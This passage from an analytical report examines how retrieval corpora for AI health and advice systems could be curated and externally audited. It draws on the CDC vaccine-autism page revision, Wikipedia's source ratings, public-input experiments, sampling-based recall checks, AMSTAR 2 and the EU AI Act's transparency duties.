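Health questions raise a different concern because the sources have fewer independent origins than their number suggests. Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to the chatbot for CBS News the day after its launch, and got both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). She points out that the health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a conference that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

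The secretary's influence extends to expert panels. In *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026), HHS, the health department, announced eight new members of the body that grades evidence on screening and prevention. A corpus could count the task force's recommendations, the CDC's pages and the department's press releases as three sources, even though the secretary can influence all three. Just as reviewers avoid counting multiple reports of one trial as separate studies, curators should avoid treating agreement among bodies under the same official as independent confirmation. To do this, they should record who can appoint, dismiss or instruct the people behind each document.

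The chatbot's health answers did not always follow the secretary's views, however. When Legum asked about Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children, it said there was no such requirement, and used CDC material to explain that with combination vaccines, children get fewer injections than the number of diseases they are vaccinated against.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

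For years the CDC told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it revised the page to call this "not an evidence-based claim", saying studies had not ruled out a link. POZ reports that Kennedy told *The New York Times* he had personally ordered the change. Abigail Tighe, who heads a group of current and former public health staff, said nobody had asked the CDC's developmental disability specialists for input.

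The new wording depends on a standard of proof that no safety claim could meet. A study can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, but not that it is exactly zero. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2025 Andersson and colleagues found no link between autism and aluminium from childhood vaccines in about 1.2 million children. Researchers have studied some other vaccines less. A careful page could have included this and rated the certainty of the evidence for each vaccine, instead of treating the whole question as open.

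KFF Health News reports that Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator whose vote helped confirm Kennedy, called any statement that vaccines cause autism "wrong" and "irresponsible", and that leading autism research and support groups condemned the edits. In August 2026 Trump issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

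A rule that automatically admits anything on an official health site also admits later changes to that site without review. Many curators would still be tempted by it because it is simple and looks neutral. Suppose a corpus with this rule refreshes its copy of the CDC's pages every three months. Before the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, a parent who asked whether vaccines cause autism would have received a clear no. After the next refresh, the answer could have been "studies have not ruled this out", with a citation to the CDC. The curator would have broken no rule, and the log would record only that a page had a new version.

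The invented exercise corpus has a milder form of this weakness. Its protocol admits guidance from named health bodies that list their sources, but a page can misrepresent the sources it lists. The health service could fix this in three ways.

- **Separate what a body decides from what it asserts.** The CDC is the authority on what it recommends, but its claims about what causes autism need grading like anyone else's.
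- **Hold changed pages for a person to read.** Software compares each new copy with the last. If a conclusion has changed, the old text stays in use, marked as under review, until two people have checked what new evidence supports the change.
- **Ask how the body reached its conclusion.** The questions could include whether specialists in the subject took part, and whether the body cites a systematic review.

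The last check has to apply equally to every official body, whichever direction a change goes. If a curator drops the CDC because they dislike one page, they are selecting by result and would lose a great deal of sound material on other subjects. They can defend a decision to someone who disagrees with it if they follow a rule about process and apply it equally to a change that makes vaccines look safer. The service should also keep dated copies, because an official page that has changed can just as easily be changed back.

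Official sources in the United States no longer share one position on vaccines. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are writing their own guidance. States have looked at setting their own vaccine policies, and California Healthline warns of a patchwork of recommendations. A parent who asks which vaccines a school requires needs their state's rule, but the evidence they need on whether a vaccine is safe is the same in every state.

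### Federal rules on neutral AI

The US government also has rules meant to keep ideology out of the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

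In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, on how to apply the order. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors have to supply basic documents about their models, such as an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

The emphasis on disclosure is useful, because a partisan instruction that everyone can read does less harm than a hidden one. But the rules are limited as a check on a curator in two ways, both of which would leave the executive branch judging its own work. First, the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so critics can fairly ask whether the government would enforce the order as strictly against a slant it shared. Second, the order mainly concerns what developers build into a model. Its application to instructions or source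 lists that an agency adds itself is much less clear, and that is where a problem like America.gov's would arise.

Courts can provide an outside check on curators. According to Viral Truths, a site that collects vaccine news, a federal court blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the CDC's vaccine advisory panel, and the administration argued before an appeals court on 6 October 2026 that the block was a mistake. More than a dozen states are also challenging his vaccine decisions. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a judge can more easily decide whether an official broke the law than whether a web page misreads a study.

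### How Wikipedia's editors judge sources

Wikipedia's volunteers have spent two decades deciding in public which sources to trust, with no minister or company in charge. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on a public noticeboard. If the dispute keeps recurring, someone can open a formal request for comment, which usually runs for about a month. An editor who took no part then closes the discussion, and is supposed to weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's policies rather than just count votes. Others can challenge the closure.

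Wikipedia editors keep a list of ratings for sources they have discussed repeatedly. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which means that editors should hardly ever use the source. Each entry links to the discussions behind it. An outlet can have different ratings for different subjects, as Fox News does. In 2017 editors decided against most uses of the *Daily Mail*, citing poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and a later discussion upheld the decision. A separate, stricter rule for medical claims favours systematic reviews and guidelines from recognised expert bodies over single trials or news reports.

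A curator could easily copy several parts of this, especially the links from each rating to the argument for it and the requirement that someone uninvolved close a dispute. The reasons for the ratings also mostly concern how an outlet works, such as whether it checks facts and corrects mistakes.

People disagree about whether the editors apply those reasons evenly. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its sharpest critics, argues that the list shuts out conservative outlets and has called for editors to abolish it. The editors are self-selected volunteers, most use pseudonyms, and a handful of persistent people can dominate a discussion of an obscure source. Editors must disclose if they are paid to edit, but unlike Cochrane authors, they don't have to declare shares or past jobs. The open process makes bias easier to find and argue about, but it doesn't ensure that the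 people arguing are representative of other people.

Rating whole outlets is also imprecise for a medical corpus, because a "generally reliable" journal publishes some weak trials and the *Daily Mail* may report a good one accurately. An open community would probably be most useful for spotting errors and suggesting missing documents, with trained reviewers making the final decisions on medical evidence.

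### What a panel of the public can decide

Choosing a panel at random avoids the problem of self-selection. In the best-known experiment with AI, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike, so the organisers could look for statements that were popular in every group.

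The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The team then trained a model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public's model showed less social bias across nine categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse.

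So members of the public can write rules that a developer can use without making the model worse. But the lessons for a curator are limited. The participants wrote rules for behaviour and never had to judge a trial or a guideline. The organisers screened participants for some familiarity with AI, decided how much agreement a statement needed, merged duplicates and rewrote the rest for training, so Anthropic kept a good deal of control. Looking for agreement also removes the statements that divide people. In the exercise corpus, those would include how much a relapse matters compared with a gain in fitness, one of the main questions the health service would want a panel to answer.

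In the same year, OpenAI paid ten teams to try other ways of gathering public input. It reported in 2024 that people's views often changed, sometimes from day to day. A panel that meets only once is therefore a weak basis for rules that last for years.

A public panel is probably best suited to settling the value judgements that precede the evidence review. It could decide which outcomes the protocol should list, whose experience counts, and how much risk the system should let people choose for themselves. Members would need time to hear from patients and clinicians who disagree, but would not need to learn how to use RoB 2.

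### Dividing the power

Every candidate is weak on at least one count, so it makes sense to give each the part of the job it does best and have another body check its work. The invented health service might divide the job as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing outcomes, populations and the level of caution | A public panel that includes patients | The service's board, with published reasons |
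| Writing the inclusion criteria | Specialists in review methods and long COVID | The appeals panel |
| Screening and grading documents | A separate team that can't change the criteria | The appeals panel |
| Changing the system's instructions, including when to refuse | The operator's engineers, after the rule-writers agree | The appeals panel |
| Suspending a dangerous document at once | One named clinician | Nobody for 14 days, after which the document returns unless the appeals panel agrees |

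Separating the people who write the rules from those who screen documents matters because someone who does both can adjust a rule to suit an awkward document. When the roles are separate, a screener who thinks a criterion is foolish has to persuade someone else in writing. This causes delay, and some criteria will be worse because the people who wrote them never had to use them. A trial run on 50 documents before the protocol is final would catch many of the weak criteria.

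NICE offers a model for appeals. Companies and patient groups can appeal against its draft recommendations on drugs on the grounds that it acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. A panel of people who took no part in the decision hears the appeal. If the panel upholds it, the committee usually has to reconsider. The panel doesn't write the new recommendation itself, which stops it from becoming a second curator with less expertise.

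Any user or author should be able to appeal against the admission, exclusion or grade of a document in the corpus, or against a refusal. The maker of a rehabilitation app will certainly appeal if the service excludes its trial, and more skilfully than a patient would. The service can reduce this advantage by helping patients with the appeal form. It can also count identical complaints as one appeal, so that an organised campaign gains nothing by sending a thousand copies.

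Fixed terms protect members from pressure only if nobody can dismiss them at will. Suppose the appeals panel has nine members who serve for six years, with three leaving every two years. A new minister who appoints the replacements would need at least two years to choose a majority, but one who can also dismiss members at will could do so immediately. In June 2025 US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and that month the Supreme Court confirmed that the health secretary can remove members of the Preventive Services Task Force at will. The service's rules should therefore allow dismissal only for stated reasons, such as a hidden conflict of interest, and spread the appointments among several bodies.

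Members who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons beside the decision. Readers learned of the disagreement on NICE's ME/CFS committee mainly through the press. A signed dissent in the record would have been more useful to a curator, who could have stored it with the guideline so that the system could mention it. A dissent should have to cite evidence, just as the decision does. Otherwise, members could use dissents to get unsupported claims into the corpus.

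These arrangements are elaborate for a small service. A clinic with eight documents could manage with two screeners, a published list and an agreement that a neighbouring clinic will hear any appeals. The full arrangement is justified for a service like America.gov, which answers questions for a whole country.

### Several corpora

The last way to limit a curator's power is to have several curators. A patients' organisation, a professional body and a health service could each build a corpus on exercise with long COVID under its own protocol, and the same AI system could search all of them. Sanger has similarly proposed that Wikipedia allow competing articles on the same subject.

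The gain from competing corpora is partly statistical. Suppose two corpora each lead to a wrong answer on 5% of questions, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. On another 9.5%, only one will be wrong, and the conflicting answers will alert the user. This calculation doesn't hold if the curators share sources. If both corpora automatically admit the CDC's pages, for example, both will change on the same day, and comparing them won't reveal an error in those pages. Competing corpora therefore need different curators, different criteria and at least some different documents.

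Critics raise the serious objection that people will pick the corpus that confirms what they already believe. A parent who fears vaccines would choose one curated by anti-vaccine campaigners and find the same fears repeated there, with citations and an official-looking protocol. Even an imperfect shared set of facts is valuable, because people can't argue productively about what to do if they don't agree on what has happened. Offering several corpora may also lead people to think that every question has several reasonable answers.

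One reply is that people can already do this. Anyone who dislikes one chatbot's answer can ask another, or search until they find a website they agree with, and neither will usually show how it chose its sources. A single official corpus also unites people only while they trust it. The paediatricians in Brown's report had relied on one source, the CDC. They stopped using it because it changed, not because a rival drew them away, and they then had to write replacements themselves.

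The rest of the reply depends on how the system is designed. The system can search every corpus by default and show where the corpora differ, so that a user has to see the disagreement before choosing a side. It can also show the criterion that causes the difference, such as whether a corpus includes patient surveys. A corpus should have to meet minimum conditions before the system includes it, such as a public protocol, disclosed interests, a log of exclusions and removal of retracted papers. Whoever enforces these conditions has real power, but it is narrower than a curator's because they can reject a corpus only for how it was built.

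These conditions would keep out carelessly built collections more reliably than deliberately biased ones. A campaign group with enough money could meet every condition and still choose criteria that favour its conclusion. Readers who compared the protocols would see this, but many won't compare them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who see conflicting answers from two corpora become better informed or just choose the answer they prefer, so the case for having several corpora rests more on the danger of a single curator than on evidence that several work well.

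One corpus is enough for questions that a statute or an official figure can settle. Competing corpora are more useful for questions of judgement in law and personal finance. On those questions, a landlords' association and a tenants' union would choose different documents, as would a bank and a debt charity, and each could defend its choice.

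## Auditing a corpus from outside

A curator can publish a protocol and then ignore it, so someone outside the organisation has to check what the curator did. This auditor can't repeat the whole selection, so they have to work from the curator's records and a sample of the documents.

### What the records can prove

An auditor of the invented corpus on exercise with long COVID would need seven records.

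| Record | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dated protocol | The criteria existed in this form on a certain date | Whether the curator had already tried out other criteria |
| Search log | Which queries the curator ran, where and when | Which documents no query would have found |
| Exclusions with reasons | Whether the curator considered a particular document, and whether the reason fits the criteria | How many other exclusions were mistaken |
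| Grades, with the judgements behind them | Whether a second team reaches the same rating from the same paper | Which team is right if they differ |
| Disclosures | Who declared an interest, and who stood aside from which decisions | Interests that nobody declared |
| Versions | Which documents the system could search on a given day | Why it retrieved one and not another |
| Answer log | Which passages the model received before it wrote an answer | Whether those passages determined the answer |

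The records are most useful together. Suppose a user complains that on 3 March the service encouraged jogging and never mentioned relapse. The answer log shows that none of the passages the system retrieved came from the guidance on relapse. If the guidance was in that day's version of the corpus, the system's search failed to find it. If it wasn't, the reason should be in the exclusion log. If the guidance isn't listed there either, the curator's queries probably missed it. The auditor can test whether the passages caused the bad answer by asking the question again with different ones, if the vendor still offers that version of the model.

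Curators keep these records themselves, so they could later rewrite them. An auditor can detect this with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes. The health service could send each record's hash to an outside repository on the day it makes the record, and the auditor could later compute the hash again. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since that day. The entries may still have been false from the start, so the auditor also has to read some of the documents.

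### How much a sample of the exclusions proves

In the invented corpus, screeners excluded 4,330 of 5,000 records on title and abstract, and ten of those were eligible. The auditor doesn't know this and rereads 300 of the exclusions, picked at random. Each of the ten has a 4,030 in 4,330 chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(4,030 / 4,330)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

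The auditor therefore has nearly an even chance of finding nothing wrong, assuming they recognise every eligible record. At 86.6% sensitivity, the average for one person in the crowd screening trial, the chance rises to 54%.

A clean sample does at least limit how many mistakes there can be. By a common rule of thumb, if something never turns up in *n* random items, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, and 1% of 4,330 is about 43 documents. The screeners admitted 190 eligible documents, so in the worst case

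screening recall = 190 / (190 + 43) ≈ 82%

The same clean sample supports the claims that at least 99% of the exclusions were correct and that the screeners found at least 82% of the eligible documents. A curator will prefer to quote the first figure, but the second matters more to users. Stricter claims about recall need much larger samples.

| Claim | Most eligible documents the screeners can have missed | Size of clean sample needed |
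|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 21 | About 550 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 10 | About 1,030 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 1 | About 3,360 |

A larger sample is also more likely to include a missed document. The true recall in the invented corpus is exactly 95%, and a sample of 1,030 would have a 93% chance of containing at least one of the ten missed documents. If it did, the auditor couldn't confirm the 95%, although it is true. Even rereading half the exclusions would give only about an 83% chance of confirming that recall is at least 90%. A curator should therefore promise recall well below what the screeners probably achieved.

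Random sampling is a slow way to find mistakes. The auditor could also search the exclusions for words that patients use for a relapse, such as "crash", or read the 200 that a language model ranks as fitting the criteria best. Such targeted searches would probably find more missed documents per hour, but they give no upper bound on how many remain, so the auditor should use them alongside random sampling and report the results separately. The curator must hand over the full list before the auditor draws the sample, or somebody could revise the sampled entries first. The 190 admitted documents are few enough to check in full.

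### AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

Researchers already audit systematic reviews in much this way when they write overviews. Many of them use AMSTAR 2, a checklist of 16 items that the rater answers with "yes", "partial yes" or "no". *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy*, an overview of dental research, lists the seven items that count as critical:

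- a protocol written before the review
- a comprehensive search
- a list of excluded studies with reasons
- an assessment of risk of bias in the included studies
- sound methods for pooling results
- attention to risk of bias when interpreting the findings
- an assessment of publication bias, where applicable

Raters judge a review by the number and severity of its flaws rather than by adding up points. *What is the volume, quality and characteristics of evidence*, an overview on occupational health, explains that a review with one critical flaw rates "low" and a review with more than one rates "critically low", however well it does on everything else. A review without critical flaws rates "moderate" if it has more than one lesser weakness, and otherwise "high". Most of the critical items, apart from the one on pooling, would also suit a corpus. On this scale, a corpus whose curator did everything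 else well but kept no list of exclusions would rate "low".

ROBIS relies more on judgement. *ROBIS*, the paper that introduced it, divides the appraisal into three phases. Raters may first check whether the review is relevant to their own question. They then look for problems in four areas: eligibility criteria, search and selection, data collection and study appraisal, and synthesis. Finally, they judge the overall risk of bias, considering whether the reviewers' conclusions account for those problems. *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024* adds that raters answer signalling questions much like those in RoB 2 and rate the risk as low, high or unclear. ROBIS would suit an auditor who wants to know whether a curator's criteria existed and were reasonable.

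Few reviews do well on AMSTAR 2. The table shows ratings from four overviews: *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, *Quality assessment and umbrella review of systematic reviews about dance*, *An overview and single-arm meta-analysis of immune-mediated adverse events following COVID-19 vaccination*, and *Redefining Knee Arthroplasty*.

| Subject of the reviews | Critically low | Low | Moderate | High | Total |
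|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probiotics for irritable bowel syndrome | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Dance for Parkinson's disease | 38 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 55 |
| Immune reactions after COVID-19 vaccination | 34 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 42 |
| Robot-assisted knee replacement | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| All four | 94 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 134 |

Across the four subjects, 119 of the 134 reviews (89%) rated low or critically low. The subjects aren't a random sample of medicine, so this is not an estimate for all published reviews. In the small group on knee replacement, half the reviews rated above low.

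Reviewers neglect the list of excluded studies more than any other record. All 27 probiotics reviews lacked an adequate one. *COVID-19 and common mental health symptoms in the early phase* reports that none of its reviews had one, although 61% had a prior protocol. It also says three reviews met every critical requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the missing lists, so appraisals need checking too. All 27 probiotics reviews met the item on the reviewers' own conflicts of interest, but 25 did not report who had funded the studies they included.

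### When the paperwork is complete and the corpus is still bad

These ratings suggest a serious objection to borrowing the reviewers' rules. If most reviews labeled systematic fail a basic check, the same label on a corpus could give users unwarranted confidence. Even a perfect record may not help, since a curator who faithfully applied biased criteria would pass an audit, much as the vaping review with tobacco links was rated "high" on AMSTAR 2.

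Most of the poorly rated reviews, however, failed because they had not followed the method. Of the 27 probiotics reviews, 21 fell short on the protocol and 18 on the search. This is a reason to check whether curators follow the rules rather than to drop the rules, which also made these failures visible.

The objection holds for slanted criteria, because records can show only whether the curator followed them. An audit therefore needs a second part, in which specialists who disagree about exercise judge the criteria. The auditor also compares the system's answers with those from a corpus built on different criteria. The auditor should publish the results of this part separately from the check of the records, so that nobody can advertise complete records as proof of good advice.

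A poor rating doesn't make a review's conclusions false either. A curator who excluded every review rated low or critically low would have lost 119 of the 134 above, including some that were probably right. It seems better to store the rating with the reasons for it, and to prefer a higher-rated review where one exists.

### Datasheets

AI developers have their own documentation tradition. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have a datasheet in which its makers answer standard questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Model cards do something similar for trained models.

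A datasheet covers some things that a reviewer's records leave out, such as whether the people described in the data consented and which uses the makers advise against. But it mainly describes the finished collection. The makers can write it at the end and don't have to list what they rejected, so an auditor couldn't use it to recalculate screening recall or show that a criterion came before the results. A curator could use a datasheet as a readable introduction to a corpus and link it to the protocol and the logs.

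Voluntary documentation also tends to be patchy. An analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, found that only 44.2% of models had a model card (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some of this documentation. Two of its requirements concern the choice of data, but neither clearly covers a retrieval corpus.

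| | Public summary of training content | Data governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What they must do | Publish a summary of the data used in training, on an official template | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias and gaps |
| In force | Since 2 August 2025 for new models. Older models have until 2 August 2027 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
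| Enforcement | Since 2 August 2026 | Not yet |

#### The public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Because the law refers only to training, the Commission leaves documents used in retrieval out of the mandatory sections, unless the model actively learns from them. It acknowledges in a footnote that such documents may significantly influence a model's output, and lets providers disclose them. A health service that fine-tunes a model extensively enough to become the provider of a new one has to summarise only the data it added.

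Even for training data, the summary is much less detailed than a reviewer's log. Providers list large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They needn't name individual works or give the exact mix of sources. The Commission also deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", which is what someone auditing the selection of sources would most want to see. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers who continue training must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Providers who fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

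Compliance was slow. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and one similar document. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list kept by Blankvoort's research group, linked to 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. The group gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, a model from a Swiss public initiative, got an A and an A+.

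The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) accuses most providers of treating the summaries as a box-ticking exercise. Providers often named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and none of the summaries the group had found by August listed the specific websites the provider had crawled. Some providers said only that they "may use" a certain filter. A corpus's exclusion log would be similarly hard to audit if it gave "not relevant" as the reason 4,000 times.

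The group's grades also have limits. One person scored each of the first five summaries on up to 242 points, and a second person then checked the scores with the first, so they didn't work independently, which Cochrane requires of its screeners. The image company Bria scored 94.7% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

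Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. But the Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work, so a complaint about one missing or misused document would have to go elsewhere.

#### Data governance for high-risk systems

The duties in the European Commission's *Article 10* are closer to a reviewer's protocol. Providers must examine their design choices, the origin of their data, the assumptions behind it, possible biases, and gaps. But the article refers to training, validation and testing data. A collection of documents that a finished model searches doesn't fit any of these categories well, although a court or regulator might read the article more broadly. The Commission's non-binding summary says the requirements apply to all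 datasets in high-risk systems, while the legal text limits them to testing data if developers didn't train a model.

These duties would not apply to many advice systems anyway. The high-risk uses described in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The invented exercise service does none of these things, and would probably count as high-risk only if regulators treated it as a medical device that needs outside approval.

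The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the dates for general-purpose model duties did not change.

### Copyright, secrecy, live search and cost

A curator who is willing to be audited may still be unable to hand over the documents, because a licence to use journal articles in an AI system seldom allows the curator to share them. Most of the audit can be done without the curator's copies. The curator can publish the title, DOI, version and grade of each document, and an auditor with a university library's subscriptions can get the text independently. Comparing hashes of the text would show whether both have the same copy, though even a trivial difference in formatting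 changes the hash. For the rest of the audit, the auditor can read the documents on the curator's premises.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because companies can apply the term to almost any choice they make. California also requires developers to describe their training data, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions. One remedy is an auditor who sees everything under a duty of confidentiality and publishes only the conclusions. The EU Act already has a version of this in *Article 74*, which lets authorities get full access to the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. The curator shouldn't be able to pick the auditor or veto the findings, so a regulator could assign auditors and collect the fee. Outsiders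 would still have to trust the auditor, so a public body with no competitors has little reason to use this arrangement instead of publishing its records.

A curator can also answer questions about single documents. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular website. Similarly, a curator could offer a page where anyone can enter a DOI and learn whether the corpus includes the document and, if not, why. This would give a wronged author an answer without publishing the whole list, although a competitor could reconstruct the list by looking up enough DOIs.

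Access to a corpus doesn't help much if nobody wrote down the decisions behind it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices that companies would fill in, without being told what to choose. A protocol records the equivalent choices for a corpus, so a bound auditor should ask for it before asking for the data.

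Systems that search the live web have no fixed corpus to audit. The same question can bring up different pages an hour later, and a page may change or vanish before the auditor sees it. The operator can still publish a rule about which sites and types of page the system may use, and save the dated text of every page the model received. An auditor then samples answers instead of documents. If none of 300 random answers used a page that breaks the rule, probably at most about 1% of all answers do. For a service that answers a million questions a year, that could still be 10,000 answers. The saved pages don't show which pages the search engine left out. Running the fixed test questions every month and storing the full list of results would reveal some of them.

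The time an audit takes depends mostly on how much the auditor reads. If rereading an excluded abstract from the invented corpus takes one minute and checking an admitted document takes ten, then rereading 300 exclusions takes 5 hours and checking all 190 admitted documents takes about 32. Regrading 20 results takes about 10 more, at the 31.5 minutes each that Huang and colleagues measured, which brings the total to 47 hours, a little over a working week. Supporting a claim of 95% recall would add about 12 hours of reading, and a second independent reader would double the total.

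A national service can afford an audit like this every year, but a small charity may not be able to. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the amended EU rules, includes a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and a short standard form for corpora would help small organisations in the same way. Organisations could also share one audited corpus and pay only for checks on what they add to it. Software can compare hashes, recheck the totals in the flow record and look for retracted papers at almost no cost, so the auditor can spend their time reading.

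Copyright is less of an obstacle in law because statutes and judgments are usually free to copy, though publishers' commentary is not. An auditor of legal answers should test above all whether the system used the version of the law in force on the date in question. Answers about personal finance often depend on interest rates and product terms that change daily, so the saved pages may be the only evidence of what information the system had when it advised someone to take out a loan.
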